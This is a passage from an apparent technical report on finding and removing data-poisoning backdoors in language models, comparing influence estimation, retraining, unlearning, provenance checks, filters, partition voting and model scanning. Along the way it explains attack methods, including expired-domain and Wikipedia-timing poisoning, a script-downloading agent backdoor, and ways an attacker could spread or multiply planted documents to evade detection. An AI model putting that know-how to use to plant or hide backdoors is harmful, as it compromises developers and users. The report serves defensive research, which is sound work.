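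The results depended heavily on the measure used as the query. Each ranking's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one in this test. TracIn scored 0.481 with the average loss over the whole response and 0.872 with the answer token's logit (the model's raw score for that token before it becomes a probability). Removing the 10% of examples this second version ranked highest and retraining cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, so the examples it found did cause the backdoor. Representation similarity averaged 0.492, varied widely between runs, and flagged the harmless trigger examples twice as often as random selection did.

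A gradient product based only on the final model scored at most 0.221, so TracIn's use of several checkpoints also seems to have helped. Gradient methods can find a backdoor in a fine-tuned model of this size, given a suitable query and checkpoints saved during training. On Llama 3, which had learned the backdoor less well, TracIn's best score was 0.464. Poisoned examples also made up 10% of the data, about 150,000 times their share in the C4 example.

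### What good test scores mean in a web corpus

Many studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC doesn't depend on how rare the bad examples are, so a detector with a high AUC can still produce a very large number of false alarms.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. The queries were harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and the candidates were 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. Gradient similarity separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model, even though the code has almost nothing in common with the answers on the surface.

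With an AUC of 0.865, an average of 49 million clean documents in C4 would rank above each planted one. The next table converts AUC values into the number of planted documents on a list of 10,000. It assumes that the corpus contains 250 planted documents and that scores for planted and clean documents are normally distributed with the same spread. The AUC of 0.966 is TracIn's best result on the science questions, and the last row gives the AUC needed to find 150 of the 250 planted documents in C4.

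| AUC | Planted documents found in C4 | Found among 34 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.604 | 0.03 | Almost none |
| 0.865 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.966 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.9988 | 150 | 60 |

Real scores could give better or worse results than these, because AUC summarises the whole ranking and the search depends on the very top of it. The science questions allow a more direct estimate. In TracIn's best ranking, 94.7% of the top 250 examples were poisoned. Those 250 included nearly half of all the poisoned examples and about 13 of the 4,500 clean ones. At that false positive rate, a developer would have to read about a million clean documents in C4 to find half of the planted ones.

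A ranking with many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can spare the data it discards. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples and removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers. This lowered the success rate of an automated attack on the model's safety training by up to 22% and largely preserved the model's abilities. On a small instruction set, *f-INE* (2025) placed more than 60% of the poisoned instructions about Joe Biden in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. If a similar filter removed 20% of a web corpus and 60% of 250 planted documents, 100 would remain, which might be just few enough to break the gibberish backdoor.

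### More planted documents, more chances to find one

Precision rises when an attacker plants more documents, because the detector has more targets to find. At the first example's false-alarm rate of 0.003% and a recall of 60%, precision in C4 is 0.6% for 100 planted documents, 1.5% for 250 and 23% for 5,000.

If the planted documents share a string that a text search can find, one of them is enough. Let r be the chance that a given planted document makes the list. If the documents' chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the k documents does so is

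1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

The table shows the recall needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one planted document, and the recall needed to leave only 100 in the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that 100 planted documents were too few to create a working backdoor in their experiments.

| Planted documents | Per million documents in C4 | Recall needed to find at least one | Recall needed to leave 100 |
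|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.0% | None |
| 250 | 0.7 | 1.2% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 14 | 0.06% | 98% |

Planting extra documents protects the attack against partial removal but makes it easier to discover. An attacker can avoid this trade-off by writing documents that share no string or passage, so that finding one doesn't lead to the others.

### More planted documents, less influence each

The chance r is itself likely to change with k, because redundant documents mask one another. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that the backdoor's strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

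s(k) = k / (k + 150),

so that 150 documents produce half of the full effect. The influence of one more document is the slope of this curve, 150/(k + 150)². Compared with the slope at the start, before the model has seen any planted documents, that is a fraction

(150 / (k + 150))².

This fraction is 36% for 100 documents, 14% for 250 and less than 0.1% for 5,000. Now suppose that the developer computes the gradients at an early checkpoint, before the model has learned the backdoor, and that each planted document then scores 6 standard deviations above the average clean one. The next table gives the expected results for a list of 10,000 documents from C4. The last column gives the average score of all the planted documents, measured in standard errors above the average expected by chance.

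| Planted documents | Score of each, final model | Found with the final model | Found with an early checkpoint | Group average, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 3 | 98 | 22 |
| 250 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 244 | 13 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 4,800 | 0.4 |

The numbers depend on the assumed curve, but they show why a single method won't suit every attack. Averaging the scores of k planted documents reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so planting more documents makes the group easier to detect only if each document's score falls more slowly than 1/√k. Under the assumed curve, the scores eventually fall in proportion to 1/k², so the documents in a large attack no longer stand out in the final model's ranking, even though they have thoroughly changed the model's behaviour.

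The gibberish attack failed with 100 planted documents, so there would be no bad output to trace and little damage to prevent. If 100 documents are enough to teach the model a different behaviour, probably few of them are redundant, so removing one would noticeably weaken the behaviour. Scoring documents individually with the final model therefore works best in this case, and self-influence is also most likely to work here.

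The gibberish attack works with 250 documents, with some redundancy. In the simple model, ranking documents individually by scores from the final model finds none of the planted ones, but their average score as a group is 13 standard errors above chance. Even among 34 billion random groups of clean documents, the highest average would typically be only about 6.6 standard errors above chance. The developer could therefore average the scores of all pages that share a rare phrase, come from one site or appeared in the same week.

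But averaging also makes small differences between clean groups look significant. If a million pages share a menu that raises each page's score by 0.02 standard deviations, their average score is 20 standard errors above chance. The developer should compare groups of similar size and consider how large the average is as well as how unlikely it is.

With 5,000 planted documents, the developer needs gradients from before the model learned the backdoor, or scores added up over many checkpoints as in TracIn, rather than gradients from the final model. Before the model learns the backdoor, all the planted documents push it in the same direction, so counting documents with similar gradients should reveal an unusually large cluster. This depends on having saved checkpoints early enough, since the model would presumably learn the backdoor sooner from 5,000 documents than from 250. A shared trigger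 would also be easier to find without gradients, by searching for unusual strings that occur in thousands of otherwise unrelated pages.

There is little direct evidence on how k affects detection. The closest evidence comes from systems that retrieve documents to answer a user's question, rather than from training data. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the same suspicious answer in several of the retrieved documents. When fewer of the five retrieved documents were poisoned, both the attack and the detector were weaker. Lowering the threshold for how often the answer must recur recovered some of the lost sensitivity, particularly when three of the five were poisoned. Poison in a single document remains an open problem for this detector. Because retrieved documents don't change the model, masking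 doesn't arise in the same way, so the result supports only the claim that detection is easier when there are more poisoned documents to find.

### Evidence at pretraining scale

No published study seems to have planted documents in a real pretraining corpus, trained a model on it, and measured how many of those documents could be found with influence estimation. Chang and colleagues searched a whole corpus but looked for facts, while Souly and colleagues planted documents but didn't try to trace them. Most tests of attribution on poisoned data use fine-tuning data or small classifiers.

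Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) report the closest test in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. They inserted the trigger "deploy" and the target "confidential" at 1,024 places in pretraining text and fine-tuned a model of about 200 million parameters on that text. They then searched a set of 100 poisoned and 12,800 clean documents for those most similar to a triggered query. They compared the model's internal states, or features derived from them, instead of gradients.

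Triggered queries retrieved more poisoned documents than ordinary queries did, but Mack and colleagues describe the precision among the top 100 results as low. Poisoned documents made up 0.78% of the set (the paper gives 0.078%, apparently by mistake), about 11,000 times the share that 250 documents would make up in C4. The result shows that the internal states contain some trace of the poison, but not whether influence estimation would do better or worse.

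Researchers could settle the question without a very large model. They could repeat the smallest standard set-up of Souly and colleagues, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, with 100, 250, 1,000 or 5,000 planted documents. Three runs for each number and three clean runs for comparison would make 15 models. Training them all and scoring each corpus once would take about 6% as much computation as training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens.

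If documents had the same average length as in C4, each corpus would contain about 27 million of them. That is enough to measure a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which would produce about 27 false alarms. To simulate a larger corpus without further training, the researchers could score more web pages the model had never seen. They would first have to check that unseen pages score like clean pages from the corpus.

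The people running the search shouldn't know which documents are planted. They should test one query that includes the known trigger and output, one that describes only the suspected behaviour, and one made of ordinary text. For each query, they should compare the results of searching with gradients from the final model, gradients from several checkpoints, representation similarity, and a plain text search. Including clean documents that contain the trigger would show whether a method finds the cause of the backdoor or only matches the trigger string.

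The most useful result would be recall at list lengths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for each corpus size and number of planted documents. The gibberish backdoor would be the natural attack to test first because the number of documents it needs is roughly known. A second attack should spread the behaviour over documents that share no common string, since influence estimation would have a clear advantage over text search in that case.

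## Checking suspects and removing their effect

A search produces a ranked list of documents, most of which may be clean. Before changing the model, the developer needs evidence that the suspects caused the behaviour. The easiest check is to read them. After that, the developer can train the model for one step on a suspect, fine-tune a clean model on the whole list, or retrain a proxy model without those documents.

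### Reading and one-step tests

If a page contains the trigger followed by the attacker's command, a reader can usually tell that somebody planted it. But a text can look relevant and have little effect on the model. When Li and colleagues tested LoRIF, they had a language model judge how relevant the top-ranked training example was to each query. Ranking by internal states found more relevant examples than the gradient method LoGRA did, but training the model for one more step on those examples raised the probability of the output much less than training on LoGRA's. A reader can also miss real poison, since texts like those in *Winter Soldier* contain nothing recognisable.

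In the one-step test that Chang and colleagues used on factual passages, the developer trains a copy of the finished model for one step on a single suspect and checks whether the bad output becomes more likely. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead puts the 128 highest-ranked examples in one batch and keeps the original training settings. A batch can reveal effects too small to see in one document, but it doesn't show which documents produced them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, training separately on each of 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens takes only about 0.004% of the operations used for pretraining, plus the compute for the measurements.

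The test works poorly if the model already gives the bad output almost every time, because the probability can hardly rise further. Chang and colleagues saw a similar effect with facts, where a training step helped much more on questions the model had got wrong. A checkpoint from before the model learned the backdoor leaves the probability more room to rise.

A rise shows that the document would strengthen the behaviour now, but it may not have done so during pretraining. The developer should also compare the rise with and without the trigger, as when building the query. In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, the same ranking did best in both this test and retraining, which is some evidence that the test predicts the results of retraining.

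### Fine-tuning a clean model on the suspects

The next check is whether the suspects can create the backdoor in a model that doesn't have it, such as an older model or a checkpoint from before the attack. The closest evidence that this can work comes from Souly and colleagues, whose three clean Pythia checkpoints all learned the language switch from four batches of poisoned text. With 1,024 samples per batch, that is about 4,100 samples, far more than most lists of confirmed suspects would contain.

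A few hundred suspects may be enough if the developer spreads them thinly through clean text, so that the model learns from them over many updates. The learning rate matters too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. So a negative result may only mean that the learning rate was too low or the list too short.

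A positive result shows that the list contains enough poison to create the backdoor, but not that every document on it is planted or that these documents caused the backdoor in the original run. The developer could split the list and test each half, but if it contains 250 planted documents, each half would have about 125, which might be too few to create the backdoor.

### Retraining without the suspects

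Retraining a proxy model without the suspect documents tests whether the backdoor depends on them. If the backdoor disappears, the suspects were probably necessary, but confirming this requires a control group of models trained without an equally large random set of documents.

The control matters because a backdoor can disappear for other reasons. Hu and colleagues' experiments with agents showed that training runs with the same settings can produce backdoors of very different strength, so one retrained model without the backdoor proves little. Suppose the developer trains three models without the suspects and three without randomly chosen documents, and only the first three lack the backdoor. If it made no difference which documents were removed, and three of the six models lacked the backdoor, those three would be the ones trained without the suspects only one time in 20.

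The random documents should resemble the suspects in length and source, since removing 250 pages from one programming forum may affect the model differently from removing 250 pages from all over the web. Removing documents chosen by a classifier is a harder comparison. Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment by Louis Jaburi and others, who used attribution scores to trace broadly harmful behaviour to training data and then filtered out that data. This reduced the behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a safety classifier built to recognise harmful text.

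If removing the suspect documents doesn't eliminate the backdoor in the proxy model, they may not be poisoned, or the search may have missed too many other poisoned documents. Fine-tuning a clean model on the suspects can help distinguish these cases. If this creates the backdoor, the corpus probably contains more poisoned documents.

### The number left behind

The effect of retraining depends on how many planted documents remain, which is k(1 − r) if k were planted and the search has recall r. A search that finds 100 of 250 leaves 150, which may still be enough for the gibberish backdoor. The same 40% recall would leave 600 of 1,000, but only 90 of 150.

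Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested how removing only some of the poisoned data affects image classifiers. They added a small white patch to 500 of 50,000 training images and gave those images the same label. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and retrained. Removing less than 80% brought no improvement, and even with 80% removed, the remaining 100 images kept the backdoor working. When they instead swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, accuracy improved steadily as they removed more of the mislabeled images. A developer removing a backdoor may therefore see no progress until they have found nearly all the poisoned data.

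Goel and colleagues removed a random subset of the poisoned images, whereas an influence search should find the most influential ones first. This could make partial removal more effective, as in the *Delta-Influence* test, where removing fewer than a fifth of the poisoned images ended the attack.

The developer doesn't know k, but two independent searches can give a rough estimate, the way ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose a gradient search finds 100 planted documents, a search by website finds 120, and 60 are on both lists. The second search found 60% of the documents on the first list, so it probably found about 60% of all planted documents, which gives a total of about 200. Together the searches found 160, leaving about 40 still to be found. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same documents.

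### Retraining from scratch or from a checkpoint

Retraining the model from scratch without the documents the developer found removes everything the model learned from them. However, this requires repeating the whole pretraining run, and the new model still trains on every planted document the search missed.

Restarting from a checkpoint that predates the poison saves much compute only if the poison arrived late, for example in a recent crawl that the developer added at the end of training. If 250 planted documents are spread at random through the training run, the first one appears on average after 0.4% of the run, so restarting before it saves almost nothing. A checkpoint from 40% of the way through has been trained on about 100 of them. If 100 is too few for a backdoor, the developer could continue from there with a cleaned corpus, but any planted documents missed in the rest of the corpus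 would add to those 100.

### Unlearning from a partial list

Unlearning changes the finished model without repeating its training. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the flagged text, which makes that text less likely. Thota and Nilizadeh used a version of this on poisoned summaries. The loss has no upper limit, so the developer has to stop before the model gets worse at other tasks. Many planted documents also contain ordinary text, which the developer should leave out of this training.

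Unlearning has an advantage when the search is incomplete, because it doesn't have to expose the model to the missed documents again. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the image backdoor with only 50 of the 500 poisoned images identified. It measures how sensitive the loss is to each parameter, on the flagged images and on the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameters that matter far more for the flagged images. The method worked on the backdoor because a few parameters mattered much more for the poison than for other images. It failed on the swapped labels, where the effect was spread more widely.

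The method also lowered the classifiers' accuracy on other images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy in its tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that current unlearning methods offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers, assuming that the developer had found all the poison. Even under this favourable assumption, success varied widely with the type of attack and its setting.

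A developer who knows a language model's bad behaviour can train against it directly. Souly and colleagues did this with the language switch by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. About 100 of these examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. But this behaviour is simple and has an obvious opposite, and the researchers point out that backdoors in larger models have survived safety training in other work.

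### Suppressing flagged text during training

*IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), the work on toxic output mentioned earlier, keeps the flagged text in the corpus but trains the model not to produce it. The team first tried deletion. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, removed the examples with the most influence on toxic output, and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

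IF-Guide scores each token separately and subtracts its influence on harmless output. It then selects at most 2% of the tokens, favouring documents where high scores are concentrated, and includes the tokens next to the high-scoring ones. During training, the loss on a document is

−Σ log P(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log P(flagged tokens),

where each probability depends on the preceding text and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary training makes every token more likely, but here the second sum makes the flagged tokens less likely. The table compares this with two filters on a 1-billion-parameter model. It counts the prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

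| Treatment of the training data | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity on web text | Accuracy in predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Removing examples with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Removing examples a classifier rates toxic | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

Coalson and colleagues also used the penalty to fine-tune finished models, which lowered toxicity with hardly any loss of fluency. Fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters took about 400 million tokens and 0.13% of the compute used for pretraining.

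They didn't test planted backdoors. In principle, suppression could need lower recall than deletion, because training against the poisoned documents the developer found would counteract the ones the developer missed. But suppressing a clean page by mistake does more harm than deleting it, because it teaches the model that good text is wrong instead of just losing the page. The developer should therefore suppress only suspects that have passed the earlier checks.

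### Further clean training

Further training on clean text doesn't require finding the planted documents. Souly and colleagues tested this approach on the language switch in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained on three mixtures of clean and poisoned text until the switch worked almost every time. They then trained each model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

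The attack success rate fell slowly, and its speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. The mixtures differed in how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers tested only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

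In another test, they poisoned Pythia near the end of its training and then completed the run with clean text. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps would lower it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Clean fine-tuning worked better on Llama 3.1, where 100,000 examples brought the success rate of a backdoor planted earlier in fine-tuning close to zero. But the file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents hardly changed during two further stages of clean training. The developer therefore can't assume that a backdoor will fade, and can't measure whether it has without knowing the trigger.

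### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken others

A developer who has found one backdoor may worry that the model contains others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tests whether removing a known backdoor also weakens backdoors the developer hasn't targeted. The researchers used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They tried to give each model eight backdoors, though some didn't take hold in every model. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the trigger, the model would switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, use only capital or only small letters, or write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

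The researchers planted most of the backdoors by continuing pretraining for 50 steps, with about 500 poisoned examples for each backdoor. The Gaperon models already had the two language switches from their original pretraining. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the examples (about 200) and the text that followed it left unchanged. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. They trained a control model for the same number of steps without any triggers.

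On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely changed it. The control run had no effect on any of the backdoors, so the additional clean text doesn't explain the result. The two fixed sentences were much harder to remove indirectly, and their average success rate stayed close to 100% after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. On the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing one language switch also removed the other, so the effect can extend to backdoors from pretraining. Scores on three general tests stayed within about a point of the control in most models.

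Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove backdoors of their own, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's. They haven't shown that this works against a backdoor of a different form. Nearly all the triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore such sequences. In one test, the trigger for positive text was a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on this emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one.

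The researchers also found that removing one backdoor weakened a second when it changed the model's internal activity in much the same way as removing the second directly. Across the backdoors in the larger Llama model, the average rank correlation between the difference in these changes and the second backdoor's remaining success rate was 0.93. Calculating this difference requires the second backdoor's trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed, so a developer can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

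## Defences that do not use influence, and poisons that survive them

An influence search begins after a model has trained on the planted documents. Developers can also try to keep those documents out of the corpus, train the model so that a few hundred of them have no effect, or check the finished model without looking at its training data.

### Provenance and fixed snapshots

A provenance record lists where each document came from and when the crawler fetched it. Such records matter most for data sets that consist only of web addresses, because every developer has to download the content again. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) proposes storing a cryptographic hash with each address, which is a short code computed from the content that changes whenever the content does. The developer discards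 every download whose hash doesn't match. The check takes hardly any compute, but it also discards a lot of clean data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one such data set, 2.9 million were still online five years later, and only 1.1 million of those matched.

The same paper describes an attack on Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of all its articles. An attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can edit it just beforehand, so the copy includes the edit even if somebody soon reverts it. The researchers estimate that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, so copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

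Neither measure would catch 250 documents that an attacker had published on ordinary websites before the first crawl. A matching hash shows that a page hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, but the page could already have been poisoned by then. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators. The paper suggests relying on consensus, for example by trusting a claim only if it appears on many sites. The attacker would then need more sites, but the developer would lose any information that appears on only one.

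Developers can still use provenance to block some ways of planting documents. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, or filtering them separately from the main text. WordPress accounts for 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, so rules for that platform would cover most of them. They also suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added user text as riskier. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. If a developer kept only 40% of anonymous pages, about 100 of 250 planted documents would remain, but the attacker could make up for this by planting 625.

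Limiting the number of pages from any one site has a similar weakness. Suppose again that the attacker has put 50 documents on each of five sites, in a corpus of 260 million documents from a million sites. A limit of 20 pages per site would leave 100 planted documents, but it would also cut the corpus to at most 20 million documents. An attacker who instead put one document on each of 250 sites would not be affected.

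### Duplicates, quality filters and review by a language model

Deduplication requires no knowledge of the attack, and most developers do it anyway. It removes planted documents only if they repeat one another. When Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication, it did not change how many planted comments survived, presumably because each was on a different page. Deduplication would also miss the gibberish documents, which contain different random tokens, and Poison Fountain's documents, whose defects rarely recur.

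Quality filters also need no knowledge of the attack, and they take little compute. But an attacker can make up for the losses Graf and colleagues measured by planting 18 times as many comments. A perplexity filter would probably catch most of the gibberish documents, along with server logs and other harmless noise, but it would keep the ordinary prose that worked best for the agent backdoor.

A language model could instead read every document and flag any that look like poison. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations to read C4 and 2.4 × 10²³ to read 15 trillion tokens. The larger figure is less than 1% of the operations needed to train a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text.

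False alarms are a bigger problem than compute. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of reviewer on fine-tuning data. The basic reviewer reads 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removes every example that matches them. The informed reviewer receives a full description of the attack. On data with a visible trigger word, the basic reviewer found every poisoned example, but it also flagged 7.8% of the examples in a clean data set. At that rate, it would flag 28 million documents in C4. It would also almost certainly miss the poison there, because a random sample of 1,000 documents from C4 has less than a one in a thousand chance of including any of 250 planted ones.

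The informed reviewer found all the poisoned examples in four other attacks and flagged at most 0.07% of the clean ones. A rate of 0.07% would still produce about 256,000 false alarms in C4. To use this reviewer, the developer would also have to know what the attack looked like.

### Outlier tests on embeddings

Outlier tests turn each document into a vector, using a text-embedding model or the internal states of the model being investigated. Activation clustering checks whether the vectors within each class form two separate groups. The spectral signatures method subtracts the average vector, finds the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most, and flags the documents furthest out in that direction.

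Neither test requires knowing the trigger or the bad output. An embedding model with 100 million parameters could process C4 with 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 0.4% of what gradient scoring takes. But both tests work best when the data has labelled classes, which pretraining text lacks, and when poison makes up a noticeable share of a class.

A short calculation shows why the share matters for spectral signatures. Suppose that a share p of the documents lies at a distance d from the rest in one direction. This adds about pd² to the variance in that direction. To stand out, the addition has to be comparable to σ², the variance of clean text in its most variable direction, so the distance has to be about

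d ≈ σ/√p.

If 1% of the documents are planted, a distance of ten standard deviations is enough. For 250 documents in C4, the distance would have to be about 1,200 standard deviations, far more than ordinary embeddings allow. The test is more likely to work within a small part of the corpus, such as 25,000 pages from one forum that contain all 250 planted documents, but the developer would first need a reason to examine that forum.

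### Splitting the data and voting

Partitioning limits the effect of planted documents without identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on each test input. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding one example changes only one part.

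An inserted example can therefore change at most one vote. In the worst case, it takes a vote from the winning answer and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, an attacker who inserts k examples can't change the result as long as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

This guarantee, known as a certificate, holds whatever the examples contain. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted examples for handwritten digits, but only nine for CIFAR-10. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't already fool models trained on clean data.

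To certify an answer against 250 planted documents, the developer needs it to beat the runner-up by at least 501 votes, which takes 501 models even if they all agree. If 80% of the models vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the developer needs 835 models.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to language models, which vote on each token or on a whole phrase. One kind of certificate guarantees that an attacker can't change the output at all, and a second guarantees that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. The second usually tolerates more poison because the attacker has to move votes to one specific answer.

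In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of AI agents calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The median certificate covered 249 changed examples, the most that 500 votes allow. The models together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would avoid the delay.

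These certificates don't cover documents planted in the pretraining corpus, because all 500 copies came from the same pretrained model. To cover those documents, a developer would have to pretrain at least 501 models on separate parts of the corpus. With 15 trillion tokens, each model would get about 30 billion, enough to train 1.5 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Running them all would take as much compute per token as a single 750-billion-parameter model, but the answers would probably be little better than one small model's.

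*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) lists the same drawbacks for this family of defences, including that they may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting may be within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

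A developer who doesn't need a guarantee could use far fewer models. If five models each train on a fifth of the corpus, each will see about 50 of 250 planted documents, which is probably too few to learn the gibberish backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker also found that voting protects against more changes to the training data than it is guaranteed to withstand. They altered a tenth of the examples in a set of human preferences and divided the set among 20 models, a number that guarantees protection against at most nine changes. In the case where the attack did best against a single model, voting reduced its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

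### Scanning the finished model

A scan of the finished model doesn't need the training data, so a larger corpus doesn't increase the compute it takes. Its chance of success depends on how well the model learned the behaviour, not directly on how many documents taught it. One kind of scan, described earlier, tries to recover the trigger from the weights or from sampled text. Another tries to recover the bad output without knowing the trigger.

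A backdoored model may complete the attacker's whole text once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT, a scanner of the second kind, therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues them all in the same way. This works poorly for code because harmless programs also repeat common phrases and the same security flaw can take many forms. Even when researchers supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the attacker's code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

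*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that compares the structure of generated code instead of its exact tokens, and so ignores differences such as variable names. If many continuations share a structure, a language model checks it for a security weakness. CodeScan correctly classified more than 97% of 117 models, the largest with 34 billion parameters. The developer has to name the weaknesses to look for and supply suitable prompts.

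A scan that tries 50,000 tokens on 20 prompts each, generating 60 tokens every time, would take less than 0.01% of the operations used to pretrain a 13-billion-parameter model. The scan would miss the gibberish backdoor, which has no fixed text to recover. It might find the command in the agent backdoor, but Yan and colleagues tested only models poisoned during fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues consider monitoring the agent's actions more practical than relying on clean data. A monitor could block any command that downloads and runs a script from an unfamiliar address, whatever training data led the model to issue it. Monitoring helps against triggers such as ordinary file paths, which the developer can't remove from prompts without making the agent less useful. But a monitor has to run for as long as the agent does, and it detects only the kinds of harm the developer has thought of.

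### Phantom Transfer

Phantom Transfer is the hardest published test of defences that work on the data. Draganov and colleagues released this attack on fine-tuning in February 2026 and later revised it. It makes a model favour a chosen person, country or religion. The training examples are short, ordinary answers to general questions and don't mention the target. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from text that has no visible connection to that preference.

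The researchers used 52,000 questions and four targets: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. They fine-tuned four models on the poisoned data and asked each, in 50 ways, to name its favourite religion, leader and so on. The attack worked for nearly every combination, whereas models fine-tuned on clean answers almost never named the target.

They then tried 11 treatments of the data, one of which removed a random 10% as a control. The table shows, for some of them, how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target. Three used information that a real developer wouldn't have. The word-frequency filter compared the data with a clean version, the reviewer had a full description of the attack, and the classifier was trained on examples of the poison.

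| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Informed language-model reviewer | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewording every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
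| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

None of the treatments worked reliably. The word-frequency filters and reviewers caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. On this model, rewording cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, although Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from rewording as marginal. Rewording still left a clear preference in every case, and the rate for the United Kingdom went up.

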